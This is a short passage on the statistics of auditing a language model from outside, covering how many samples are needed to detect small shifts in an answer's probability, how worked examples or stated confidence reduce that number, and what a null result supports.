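Researchers can still estimate probabilities by sampling, but detecting small shifts takes many samples. For a single prompt, an 80% chance of distinguishing a probability of 1.0% from one of 1.5% requires nearly 8,000 samples in each condition. Adding worked examples to the prompt can reduce this number by moving the answer's probability closer to 50%. The same shift of 0.4 in log-odds would then raise the probability from 50% to 60%, which takes only about 400 samples per condition to detect. This works only if the examples don't change the signal's effect, and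 the result applies to the new prompt. Asking the model to state its confidence requires even fewer samples, and in Ferrara's experiment it revealed a difference that the yes–no answers did not.

If these tests find nothing, outsiders can say that the answer did not appear in a given number of samples, or that its rate differed by less than a stated bound. If the interface samples at a temperature of 1 and discards no tokens, that bound also applies to the change in the answer's probability for that prompt. If the settings are unknown, the claim covers only the text that the interface returns.
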